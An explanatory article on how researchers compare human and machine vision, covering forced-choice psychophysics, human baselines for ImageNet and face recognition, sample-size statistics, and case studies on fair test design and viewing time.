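# Comparing human and machine perception: test design, unfamiliar images and adversarial images

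## What it means to compare a person and a machine on the same image

Studies that compare human and machine perception show the same images to people and to artificial vision systems, then compare their answers. Engineers run these studies to learn how good their systems are, while psychologists and neuroscientists use them to learn whether such a system can serve as a model of human sight. Much of this work tests object recognition, which here means naming the main thing in a photograph.

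A trial in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) follows the usual form. A student sits in a dark room, chin on a rest, 123 centimetres from a monitor. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds. A photograph replaces it for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move around it, and then a patch of random noise replaces the photograph for another 200. Sixteen icons appear, including a dog, a knife, an oven and a truck. The student has 1.5 seconds to click on the one that fits the photograph, and must guess if unsure. A typical session has 1,280 such trials and lasts 47 minutes.

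The machine in this trial is an artificial neural network, and it receives the same kind of photograph, encoded as a grid of numbers. One pass of arithmetic turns the grid into 1,000 scores, one for each category the network has learned. Those categories are much finer than the icons (over a hundred are breeds of dog), so the researchers added up the scores under each of the 16 headings and took the heading with the highest total as the network's answer. This choice favours a heading with a hundred subcategories over one with only a few. For that reason, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), who ran a later version of the trial in *LAION-C*, averaged the scores instead.

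### The machines

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. It is trained on examples instead of being given rules written by hand. Its builders start with a network of many simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength, and feed in a training set of images whose labels they know. An algorithm gradually changes the connection strengths so that the right labels score higher. The builders then measure accuracy on a test set of images they held back. A high test score shows that the network hasn't merely memorised its training images. It is weaker evidence of how well the network handles other kinds of image, because the training and test images usually come from the same source.

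Many of the experiments in this field use ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers entered the name of each category into several image search engines, in several languages, and then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. An annual contest used a subset of ImageNet, which from 2012 had 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (a test set with public answers) and 100,000 for the final test. A network described as "trained on ImageNet" has generally been trained on this subset. The photographs in the student's trial came from its training images, so the networks had already learned from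 clean versions of pictures that the students were seeing for the first time.

The 2012 contest made neural networks the standard tool of computer vision. A network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4%, from 25.8% the year before. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the five best guesses. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that the best error rate had since fallen below 1%.

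AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that Lindsay (2020) explains in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. The network slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image and computes how strongly the pixels at each position match it. One filter might respond to vertical edges. The results form a feature map, which records where the match was strong. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of an edge matters less. Further layers apply more filters to these maps and respond to larger and more complex patterns, until a last layer produces one score per category. The idea goes back to the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at one place and angle, and others that respond to a bar at the same angle anywhere nearby.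 VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are used in many of the experiments, are later convolutional networks.

The vision transformer came from language processing. The version in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and processes the sequence much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Every patch can influence every other from the first layer on. A convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related and to recognise a cat on the left of an image in the same way as a cat on the right. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples, and it needs a great many. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the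 transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed them.

Multimodal models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Li and colleagues tested, take images and text together and answer in text. They have no fixed list of labels, so the experimenter puts the question in words and, for a trial like the student's, names the 16 options. The experimenter can ask such a model almost anything one could ask a person about a picture, but the wording of the question becomes part of the experiment.

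### How psychophysics measures people

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses depend on the physical properties of what they see or hear. Its standard tool is the forced-choice task, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers and may not say "I don't know". People differ in how sure they want to be before answering, so without this rule a cautious observer would score lower than a bold one who sees no better. The rule also fixes the chance level, which is the score expected from pure guessing. Chance is 50% with two equally frequent categories and 6.25% with 16, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing in a two-way task but well above chance in a 16-way one. A network always returns an answer, so it meets the rule automatically. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, students failed to click an answer in 1.91% of trials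 on average, and those trials counted as errors.

The short display and the patch of noise are meant to limit feedback in the brain. Signals travel from the eye through a series of visual areas, but they also travel back from later areas to earlier ones, and this feedback can refine a first impression. Most of the networks in these comparisons run only forwards. Showing a second pattern right after the image, a technique called backward masking, is meant to hold people to something like a single forward pass by disturbing the image's traces before much feedback can act on them. There is good evidence that a forward pass is enough for simple judgements. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports that people can tell in less than 150 milliseconds whether an unfamiliar scene contains an animal, and that their earliest correct responses are essentially unchanged by a mask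 arriving about 30 milliseconds after the scene.

Masking does not lower people's accuracy equally on every image, though. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* compared accuracy with and without a mask across 17 kinds of altered image. The mask lowered accuracy on the eight hard kinds and had no detectable effect on the nine easy ones. Viewing times also differ widely between studies, so any figure for human accuracy applies to a particular viewing time. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) displayed images for 25 milliseconds, while Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds. An ordinary classifier has no viewing time, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) points out.

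Psychophysicists also rarely report only one accuracy figure. They vary the strength of the stimulus, for example by adding more and more noise to a photograph, and plot accuracy at each step. The curve starts near the observer's best performance and falls towards the chance level. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, did this for five people and three networks in an early version of the experiment. The table gives two points from their curves. A noise width of 0.1 means that each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), rose or fell by a random amount of at most 0.1.

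| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% |

VGG-16 scores nine percentage points higher than the human participants on the clean images and 31 points lower on the noisy ones. Someone who had tested only one kind of image would have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion.

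The same approach works for pictures with no right answer. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the share of "rabbit" answers that 19 people and eight classifiers gave to the same 300 duck-rabbit images. Such a curve shows an observer's bias (how far the observer leans towards one animal) and sensitivity (how sharply the answers switch from one animal to the other).

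### Three claims behind "as good as humans"

The phrase "as good as humans" can mean three things. It can mean that the machine gets the same share of images right, that it gets the same images wrong, or, most ambitiously, that it reaches its answers in the same way as humans.

An invented example shows how they come apart. A person and two networks sort ten photographs into cars and boats.

| Photographs | Person | Network A | Network B |
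|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: cars in a street | right | right | right |
| 4–5: cars under tarpaulins, beside a harbour | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6–8: sailing boats at sea | right | right | right |
| 9–10: motorboats with windscreens, at sea | right | wrong | right |
| Score | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the person and Network A have no errors in common, so equal accuracy does not imply equal errors. The person and Network B agree on every photograph. Suppose, however, that the person goes by outline and mistakes a car under a tarpaulin for a boat because it has a boat's outline, whereas Network B labels any picture with a lot of water in it "boat". They would then make the same errors through entirely different processing. More photographs of the same sort would not reveal this difference, but a photograph of a boat on a trailer in a dry car park would,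 because the person would call it a boat and Network B would label it a car.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make the same point with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different procedures. They conclude that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. They measure this similarity with error consistency, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. The claim that similar errors are necessary also needs some care, since Funke and colleagues, following the psychologist Chaz Firestone, note that two systems with similar abilities may still perform differently because of other limits, such as memory.

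Funke and colleagues drew figures out of straight lines and tested whether people and a neural network could tell if the main line formed a closed loop. People were right 88.39% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on such drawings was right 99.95% of the time. The network's score did not show that it had learned to follow a line all the way round, as a person would. When the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines without retraining the network, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while people still scored 90.52% with white lines in place of black ones. Another network, restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to contain the loop, still came close to 90%, largely because it could identify open figures from a loose end on a short piece of line. The task therefore did not require perceiving a loop. The ResNet does not seem to have relied on the same clue, and what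 it did rely on remains unclear.

How much the difference between accuracy and human-likeness matters depends on the purpose. A company that sorts photographs may need only accuracy. Lindsay observes that for a neuroscientist who wants a model of the visual system, a network that outperforms people fails to match the data just as much as one that falls short. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether current models group the parts of an image as people do, and found that accuracy and human-likeness still diverged in every family of models. The best closed commercial models, however, agreed with people about shape at least as well as people agreed with one another.

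Researchers disagree about how machine perception compares with human perception largely because the result depends on the images they use. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on photographs covered in one kind of random noise, and it beat people by a wide margin on that noise. On another kind, which looks much the same to people, it did little better than guessing. The same network can therefore outperform people or fail almost completely, depending on whether researchers test it with ordinary photographs, images of a kind missing from the training data (out-of-distribution images), or photographs with tiny changes computed to mislead a network (adversarial perturbations).

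## What a claim of human-level accuracy rests on

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a task under specified conditions, which researchers compare with a machine's score. To measure it, researchers must decide which people to test, how many, and how much to train and pay them. They must also decide which answers count as correct, and whether to report the average person's score, the best person's score or the score of the most common answers. Any of these choices can shift the human score by more than the gap between people and the machine.

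Readers often cannot find out what was decided. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce tests in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. The best-known human baseline in computer vision was published with a careful description, but later writers mostly quoted only the figure.

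### The 5% figure

Russakovsky and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest. They built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. The annotator picked five categories, and the answer counted as correct if the true label was among them, as in the contest. Untrained people found this extremely hard, and their most common mistake was to overlook a category because they didn't know it was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who had practised.

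One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The other annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and they were both wrong on 2.4% of these. The human error rate is therefore 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on the annotator, or 2.4% if only the shared images that both got wrong count as errors.

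The usually cited human error rate is 5.1%. On the labelling tool's web page, Karpathy attributes it to "our best annotators" after "a lot of training". Over a third of the errors by the annotator who scored 5.1% came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from overlooking a category. GoogLeNet missed about 22 objects because they were very small or thin, a mistake the annotator never made.

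In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on this task. *Batch Normalization* (2015) followed with 4.82%. Each result came from combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network of He and colleagues had an error rate of 5.71%, worse than the annotator's. Their combined networks beat the annotator by 0.16 percentage points, but chance in the choice of the 1,500 images could by itself have moved the annotator's figure by about 1.1 points either way. The comparison was too imprecise to show that the networks were better than even this one person.

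Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. The human error rate used in the comparison has been repeated more widely than the warning. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and credits a later network, ResNet, with being the first to beat it. In 2024 a headline in *Nature* said that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, and the article included image classification among them. The essay *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* replied that a benchmark's name describes what its makers hope it tests, so a machine can score higher than people on the benchmark without surpassing them in the ability.

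### Which labels count as correct

ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, but many photographs show several objects. One shows a groom and a gown in the foreground but is labelled "picket fence", after the fence in the background. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of the photographs with several objects, the official label does not name the object people consider the main one. Networks still predict the official label on such photographs much better than they would by picking one of the objects at random. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess, so a person who sensibly answers "gown" is marked wrong, while a network may have learned which object ImageNet tends to name.

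The contest allowed five guesses partly for this reason, but that makes other images too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of getting it right.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) allowed one guess per image but accepted any correct label. Three of the researchers judged all 182,597 labels that any of 72 networks had proposed for 40,683 images. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet images. The networks typically scored 8.9 percentage points higher on this measure than on top-1 accuracy, and 7.4 points lower than on top-5 accuracy.

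The team then measured human accuracy. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. Each then labelled the same 2,000 images, with the guide and 100 example photographs per category at hand. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image, but up to 40 minutes on some.

Half of the 2,000 images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made ImageNetV2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original. The table shows the scores of the five people and three of the networks when any valid label counted as correct. FixRes, the strongest network, had also learned from a billion Instagram images.

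| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
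| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

On ImageNet, the five people averaged 95.2%, very slightly below FixRes. FixRes was clearly better than Person A and worse than Person E. A reader could therefore defend either summary of that column, that the machine has passed humans or that humans are still ahead.

On ImageNetV2, the choice of which person and network to compare matters less, because every person outscored every network. Each person's score changed by less than one point between the two test sets, whereas FixRes's fell by 5.9 points. People also did much better than the networks on the 590 categories of objects, which exclude animals. All five people misidentified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misidentified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects.

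The people taking the test had also helped decide which answers were right, which could have inflated their scores. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images during the relabelling, so they did not look at them for six months before the test. Persons D and E had never seen them. All five later checked the labels that people had proposed, but they could not look up their own answers, and the researchers mixed in answers from networks. Persons D and E scored higher than FixRes, although D's lead on ImageNet was only 0.2 points.

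Later work questioned how much the networks' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 means. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have two or more valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such images, because a network can give a valid answer and still be marked wrong. That probably explains why the drop was 11 to 14 points under the usual scoring but 5 to 8 points when Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label. It doesn't explain the remaining 5 to 8 points, unless their lists missed many more valid labels on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

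### Which people

Although persons A to E had trained for the same task, their ImageNet scores spanned more than five points. In research on face identification, scores varied far more among people with different occupations.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on 20 pairs of photographs. People rated on a seven-point scale whether both photographs in a pair showed the same person, and the algorithms computed a similarity score. The researchers summarised each observer's answers as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect observer gets 1.

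| Observer | Number of people | AUC (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2017 algorithm | | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Forensic facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Other 2017 algorithm | | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| 2016 algorithm | | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | | 0.68 |

Facial examiners make slow, rigorous comparisons that may serve as evidence in court, while reviewers make faster ones that help the police to find leads. Super-recognisers are exceptionally good with faces but have no professional training. The developers of the 2016 algorithm could truthfully have said that it was more accurate than people, as accurate as people or much less accurate, depending on whether they compared it with students, fingerprint examiners or facial examiners.

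The groups also took the test under different conditions. Students did it in a single session, while everyone else had three months, and the facial examiners and reviewers used their usual professional tools. The researchers had picked face pairs that were especially hard for earlier students and older algorithms, so the students' score of 0.68 doesn't measure how well students match faces in general. Scores also varied widely within each group. About 35% of the facial examiners beat the best algorithm, but at least one scored below the median student.

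Combining people's answers also changes how they compare with algorithms. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four facial examiners, the median AUC rose to 1, higher than the best algorithm's. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's did equally well. Combining ten students' ratings gave only 0.88, lower than a typical examiner working alone.

It is unsettled which group of experts is most accurate. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores of 97% for super-recognisers, 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students on a difficult face-matching test. Only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners could have been due to chance.

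More recent studies measure what people can add to an algorithm. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used ratings from 73 people, from students to facial examiners, who had seen each of 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds. A face-matching network had an AUC of 0.947 on the same pairs. Averaging a person's ratings with the network's was generally more accurate than using the better of the two alone, as long as their AUCs differed by no more than 0.092. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could therefore make the network more accurate.

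The human score in such studies also depends on which machine selected the images. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people reviewed pairs of face images that one of four commercial algorithms had matched, sometimes wrongly. The reviewers caught some of the mistakes, but fewer of those that had passed a stricter security setting, and their success varied with the algorithm. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes earlier research in which examiners looking for a person in a list of candidates did worse when a more accurate algorithm had drawn up the list, because the wrong faces on it looked more like the right one.

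### How many people and how many trials

Suppose people answer 90% of an experiment's trials correctly. With 100 independent trials, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84.1% to 95.9%. With 10,000 trials, the standard error falls to 0.3 percentage points and the interval narrows to about 89.4% to 90.6%.

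The narrower interval is misleading if only a few people supplied all those trials. Answers from one person are not independent evidence about people in general, because a skilled person is skilled on every trial. If *k* people each complete *n* trials, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the average is roughly

√( *s*² / *k* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *n*) ),

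where *p* is the average accuracy. More trials shrink only the second term. Take *s* to be 5 points and the total to be 10,000 trials. With 100 people doing 100 trials each, the interval extends about 1.1 points either way. With two people doing 5,000 each, it extends about 7 points, and it would barely narrow if they carried on for the rest of their lives.

The ImageNet scores in the table above show the same effect. Treating the five people's 5,000 answers as independent gives their average of 95.2% a margin of error of 0.6 points. Calculating the margin from the spread of their five scores instead gives about 2.5 points, with an interval from 92.6% to 97.7%. FixRes, at 95.5%, is well inside that interval. Even this calculation assumes that the five were a random sample of trained annotators, but they were the researchers themselves. The 5.1% error rate came from one person, so it can't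 be used to estimate how much people differ.

Person C's steady score across ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is enough to show that a person can be equally accurate on both, which no network in the study was. It would take a larger and more varied sample to show that this is true of most people.

### What a baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, includes items on human baselines that apply just as well to image tests. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, statistics on their performance, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options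 and scoring. They also recommend reporting how far participants agreed, how many people judged each item and how they viewed it, since viewing conditions alone changed human accuracy by up to 24 points on one benchmark.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a full description of an image classification experiment. The researchers recruited 64 people through the website Prolific and paid them 12 dollars an hour. They state the age, country, language and eyesight they required. They excluded four people for careless answers, using a procedure set in advance, and collected exactly ten judgements of each image from the remaining 60.

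The next table holds the two ImageNet baselines against these recommendations.

| What to report | Russakovsky and colleagues | Shankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Two, one of whom produced the 5.1% figure | Five |
| Training | Practice on 500 and 100 images | About two months, with a written guide |
| Recruitment and pay | Not stated in the account of the human test | The researchers tested themselves |
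| Same images and scoring as the machine | Yes, for GoogLeNet | Yes |
| Resources | 13 example images per category | 100 example images per category and the guide |
| Agreement between people | Both right on 174 of 204 shared images | Separate scores, and the images that all five missed |
| Uncertainty | A significance test against GoogLeNet | A 95% interval for each person |
| Image size and viewing distance | Not stated | Not stated |

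Russakovsky and colleagues reported the original baseline fairly well. Its main weakness is the small number of people tested, which they acknowledged. The 2015 announcements have a different weakness, because they compared scores from different sets of images. The annotator had labelled 1,500 images, while the new networks' error rates came from the full test set of 100,000. Kaiming He and colleagues could not score their networks on the annotator's images alone, since the organisers had not published the test labels.

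## What makes the conditions of a comparison fair

People and machines can take the same test on the same images under very different conditions. A person looks at a screen, often for a fraction of a second, with eyes that see sharply only at the centre of gaze. A network receives every pixel equally clearly, but it may have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that these differences can make two systems behave differently even when they have the same underlying ability.

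### Performance and competence

The argument uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has just made a slip. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it. A failure alone doesn't show whether the system lacks competence or only performed badly.

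Firestone's argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour on a test reflects competence together with incidental limits, such as poor eyesight, a short memory or a restricted choice of answers.
2. People and machines have different limits.
3. They can therefore behave differently while sharing a competence.
4. So a difference in behaviour is good evidence of a difference in competence only once researchers have matched those limits or allowed for them.

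Psychologists who study infants and animals already allow for their subjects' physical limits. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall. Allowing for a limit can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation.

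Firestone calls tests of this kind species-fair and describes three ways to run them with machines.

One way to make a comparison fair is to give machines human limits. In one experiment, researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks, then computed changes to a photograph of a cat that made the networks label it a dog. Changes computed for ordinary networks are usually too small for people to see, but these looked doglike to people too, and people tended to see a dog when the picture appeared only briefly. Part of the apparent difference in how people and networks process images therefore came from limits of the human eye that ordinary networks don't share.

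The second way to make a comparison fair is to give people the same limits as machines. Many networks label a certain picture of a teapot "golf ball", while a person would say "teapot". But a network ranks all its labels, and the person gives only one. Firestone suggests asking people for a ranked list too, since "golf ball" would probably come high on it. Restricting people to a network's labels also makes them agree with the network more often than chance, even about images that look like meaningless patterns.

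The third way to make a comparison fair is to give each side a different version of the task. Psychologists who study how reward affects learning give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults, because the same reward would not appeal equally to all three. Firestone's example from machine vision is one of three case studies by Funke and colleagues, an experiment that used smaller and smaller crops of photographs.

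### Five points to check

Funke and colleagues turned concerns like these into a checklist for anyone comparing human and machine vision:

1. Isolate the property under study. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to blame a result on any one of them. It helps to build a network in which only the property of interest can do the work, such as one that sees nothing larger than a small patch.
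2. Align the conditions, and state the differences that remain. People bring a lifetime of seeing to the test, whereas a network usually has only its training images.
3. Distinguish necessary from sufficient mechanisms. One network reproduces the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture that seems to move. People need small eye movements or blinks to see the motion, and the network has neither, so it must produce the effect in another way.
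4. Test how far a finding generalises. Training networks on photographs repainted in various artistic styles helps them with several kinds of distortion, but it probably wouldn't help against adversarial perturbations.
5. Resist human bias. People who watch simple vehicles that follow a few fixed rules tend to see fear, aggression or love in their movements. They can just as easily assume that a network solves a problem in the way they would.

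The three case studies show what happens to a conclusion when someone applies these checks.

### Closed loops

The first case is the loop experiment described earlier, in which a ResNet-50 outscored people by nearly 12 percentage points. To check whether the network had learned what a closed loop is, Funke and colleagues tested it on 15 new kinds of drawing without retraining it. It did well on curved figures of moderate size, on figures with more sides and on drawings without any distracting lines, but not when the lines had a different thickness or colour.

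A network that still gives open and closed figures different scores can fail such a test simply because the dividing line between those scores is in the wrong place for the new drawings. The researchers therefore moved the line to the best position for each kind of drawing, but the network still failed.

The distracting lines in the training drawings were all fairly long, so a loose end on a short line had to belong to an open figure. The network that saw only small patches could rely on this clue. When the researchers added short distracting lines, this network failed but the ResNet-50 did not, so they think the ResNet-50 used some other clue. They had first concluded that the ResNet-50 follows a line round, as people are thought to do, but the results supported only the much weaker conclusion that the task can be solved without doing so.

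The ResNet-50's scores and people's scores are not quite comparable either, because people saw two drawings for a tenth of a second each and said which one contained the loop, while the network judged one drawing at a time. The gap between the scores is therefore poor evidence that the network is better at finding loops.

### Same or different

The second case uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems made of simple outlined shapes. In each problem, the observer must find the rule that separates two groups of images. Some rules concern position, such as whether one shape lies inside another, and others concern whether two shapes are the same.

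In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on these problems. The networks solved many of the spatial problems but performed at or near chance on the same-different ones. The researchers concluded that feedback, which the networks lacked, is probably important for such reasoning. In people, feedback supports attention and working memory.

Firestone presents this result as a difference that remains under fair testing. Human limits can't explain it, because people did better than the networks. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The images were simple, and even ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks, so the task doesn't seem tailored to people.

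Funke and colleagues noticed that the networks in that study were small, with at most six layers. They tested a ResNet-50, a much deeper network that also has no feedback and had already been trained on ImageNet. After further training on 28,000 images per problem, it scored above 90% on all 23. Feedback is therefore not necessary for these problems, although it may still help, and people may use it to solve them.

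With only 1,000 training images, the ResNet-50 did worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones. Funke and colleagues argue that this doesn't show a difference from people, because people have had years of practice at seeing whether things match. An untrained human visual system might also find the same-different problems hard to learn.

The deeper network's success shows that networks without feedback can learn such relations, but they may still learn them inefficiently, since 28,000 examples is far more than six. Lifelong practice may explain the difference, but this is very hard to check because nobody can test an adult who has never seen anything before.

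### Shrinking crops

The third case concerns how little of a photograph an observer needs. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until fewer than half of their participants could name the object. Recognition dropped abruptly at a certain point, when one more small reduction made most people fail. The recognition gap is the size of this drop. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

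People had an average gap of 0.71, while computer vision models had a gap of only 0.14 on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lack.

Researchers in the original study had chosen the crops by testing people, so each crop was at the edge of what a person could recognise. There was no reason to expect it to be at the edge of what a machine could recognise. Funke and colleagues therefore selected new crops using a network called BagNet-33. They made several slightly smaller or coarser versions of each photograph and kept the one for which the network gave the correct label the highest probability. They repeated this until every further reduction took that probability below 50%. On photographs from the original study, the average gap, meaning the drop in probability at the last reduction,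 was now 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

Another group had already found the reverse pattern on crops chosen by a machine, where a network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. The original reasoning would imply that people lack something critical for recognition, which is absurd. Funke and colleagues concluded that people and machines both depend on precise details, but on different ones.

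The figure of 0.99 warrants some caution because BagNet-33 recognised only three of the nine usable photographs well enough for the search to begin, although the gap was also large on a sample of ImageNet photographs, about 600 of which qualified. The human gap is also a difference between shares of people, while the machine gap is a difference in one network's confidence, and networks are often overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that both drops are sharp, but not that the machine's is sharper.

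### How viewing time changes the result

Kul measured the effect of viewing time in a 2025 thesis at the University of Plymouth, and published the experiments with Wills in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026). The photographs came from ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. In one experiment, 25 people saw each of 600 photographs for 50 milliseconds and again for 200, and chose one of ten names each time. In another, people typed a one-word name for each photograph. One group of 25 saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds, and a second group looked for as long as they liked.

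The most accurate machine in both experiments was CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text. It picked from a short list in the first experiment and from ImageNet's 1,000 categories in the second.

| Task | People, 50 ms | People, longer view | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of ten names | 86% | 92% (200 ms) | 92% |
| Name the object, most of the background removed | 83% | 96% (no limit) | 75% |
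| Name the object, whole photograph | 71% | 94% (no limit) | 70% |

When naming objects in whole photographs, CoCa matched people who saw them for 50 milliseconds but scored 24 points below people who had no time limit. Many of the errors people made after a short view were reasonable guesses from a rough outline. For example, they often called a helmet a ball, mug, bowl or plate.

The answer format mattered almost as much. In a third experiment, 398 people saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds, as part of the same set used in the naming task, but chose from nine names. They scored 86% and CoCa scored 92%. Compared with naming, the short list raised people's scores by about 15 points and CoCa's by about 22, so CoCa led where the two had tied. The other networks also received extra training on the listed categories before the multiple-choice tasks. Kul warns that this may exaggerate what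 machines can do relative to people.

Viewing time and when people read the question can also change whether models outscore people on questions about pictures. Kang and colleagues gave people 960 two-choice questions. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people in the first condition, but only six did in the second, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6-Luna.

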